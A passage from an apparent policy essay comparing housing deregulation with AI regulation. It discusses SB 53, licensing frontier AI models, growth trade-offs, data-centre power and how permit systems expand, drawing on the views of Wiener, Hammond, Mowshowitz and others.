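| Who decides what is safe enough? | City officials, often after a hearing | The AI company | A federal agency |
| Can opponents delay the project in court? | Often | The law gives them no such power | It depends on what Congress writes |
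| What happens if officials do nothing? | The building waits | The company goes ahead | Presumably, training waits |

A housing campaigner can support SB 53 with very little inconsistency, because the law is more like requiring builders to publish their fire plans than requiring them to get a permit. Its weakness is that a company can comply by publishing a poor plan and following it.

Senator Scott Wiener's licence is harder to judge. A licence that the agency had to grant to any laboratory that accepted the standards would resemble the by-right approvals he wants for apartments, but one that officials could still refuse would resemble the permits he has spent years attacking. He also wants companies to act before any such law exists. His office published a letter in which he and the sponsors of other state AI laws called for an independently verified agreement among the leading developers,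 which would not replace legislation.

### How the two aims fit

People who hold both views usually say they judge each rule by what it does. They still have to account for the fact that neighbours don't consent to new buildings either, even though a tower can block their light and fill their street with cars. If lack of consent were enough to justify strict control of AI, it would also justify a good deal of zoning.

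The size of the harm is a better answer. In Duranton and Puga's scenario, existing residents of the seven areas would lose at most 0.046% of their consumption, while people who moved in would gain 6.55%. The residents' complaint is genuine but small, and the newcomers can't vote in a city where they don't yet live. If the fears about superintelligence are right, bystanders would lose everything. Someone who weighs harms by their size can therefore support more apartments and fewer training runs, but only if they believe the danger from AI is substantial.

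Mowshowitz also works on both because, as he told 80,000 Hours, people need "room to breathe" before they can think reasonably about AI, and someone who is terrified about money or expects a bleak future anyway has less to protect. He offers no data for this. Jones's models give it some support, because in them richer people should accept less risk of extinction. But prosperity can't be enough to make people cautious, since the leading AI companies are full of rich people who have kept building AI.

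Samuel Hammond connects the two aims more closely. He thinks the best response to AI probably combines targeted regulation with deregulation nearly everywhere else. He favours monitoring the few laboratories that can afford the largest training runs and, like Alexander, thinks disclosure would cost them little. He also warns that legislators wrote existing laws expecting officials to enforce them imperfectly. If AI makes enforcement cheap, the same laws will become much stricter without anyone voting for the change. For example, a city that now overlooks thousands of unauthorised backyard flats could use AI to find them all in aerial photographs. On Hammond's view, advanced AI therefore makes repealing bad housing rules more urgent, even for people who fear the technology.

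He also rejects the choice between accelerating and slowing down, because inventors can take technology along different paths. He argues that society could use advanced AI for science and medicine without building a single superintelligence. If narrower systems turn out to be good enough for that work, this would remove most of the conflict between restricting AI and wanting abundance.

### Where they pull apart

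Many people who want abundance don't want AI rules at all. The Abundance Institute, where Neil Chilson works on AI policy, opposed SB 1047 and supported a federal ban on state AI laws. Andreessen complained in a 2020 essay that America had stopped building things, including homes, and his investment firm also fought SB 1047. They can fairly say they are applying the lesson of zoning more consistently, unless AI is as dangerous as Wiener and Mowshowitz fear.

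They may also have more growth to lose. One year of the 10% growth that Jones assumes AI could bring would add about as much output as Duranton and Puga's entire housing reform. Anyone who wants looser zoning mainly to make people richer therefore has an even stronger reason to want AI, and building more apartments can't make up for the growth lost during a long pause.

Housing reform might speed up AI development a little. Many leading AI companies are in the San Francisco area, and cheaper homes would help them recruit. In Duranton and Puga's scenario, the area would have had 9.9 million people in 2010 instead of 7.4 million. The effect on AI is probably small, because AI researchers can already outbid most people for a home.

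Electricity is a bigger problem, because the power stations and transmission lines that reformers want approved faster would supply data centres as well as homes. The AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* argues that regulating AI goes "hand in hand" with regulating data centres. Someone who wants cheap power can't easily join local campaigns for moratoriums on data centres, but could support limits on advanced chips or large training runs without opposing new power lines.

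Zoning also shows how permit systems can spread. In 1926 the Supreme Court upheld a town's power to separate homes from industry. Cities have since added rules on lot sizes, parking and even the colour of buildings, and it took Wiener eight years to legalise apartments near stations in one state. AI licensing could expand in the same way. As better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, lawmakers would have good reason to lower the computing threshold, and each cut would extend the licence requirement to smaller developers.

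Housing reformers know some ways to limit this. Congress could make the licensing system expire unless it votes to renew it, bar competitors from suing to delay a model, and require approval of any model that passes published tests. Wyoming's deadline is harder to copy because a project is approved if officials miss it. That usually does little harm when the project is a duplex, but a dangerous AI model shouldn't get permission because an office was short of staff. Approval by right, where any project that meets published standards must be approved, also works only when officials can write down in advance what a safe project looks like. They can't yet do that for a frontier model as they can for a staircase.
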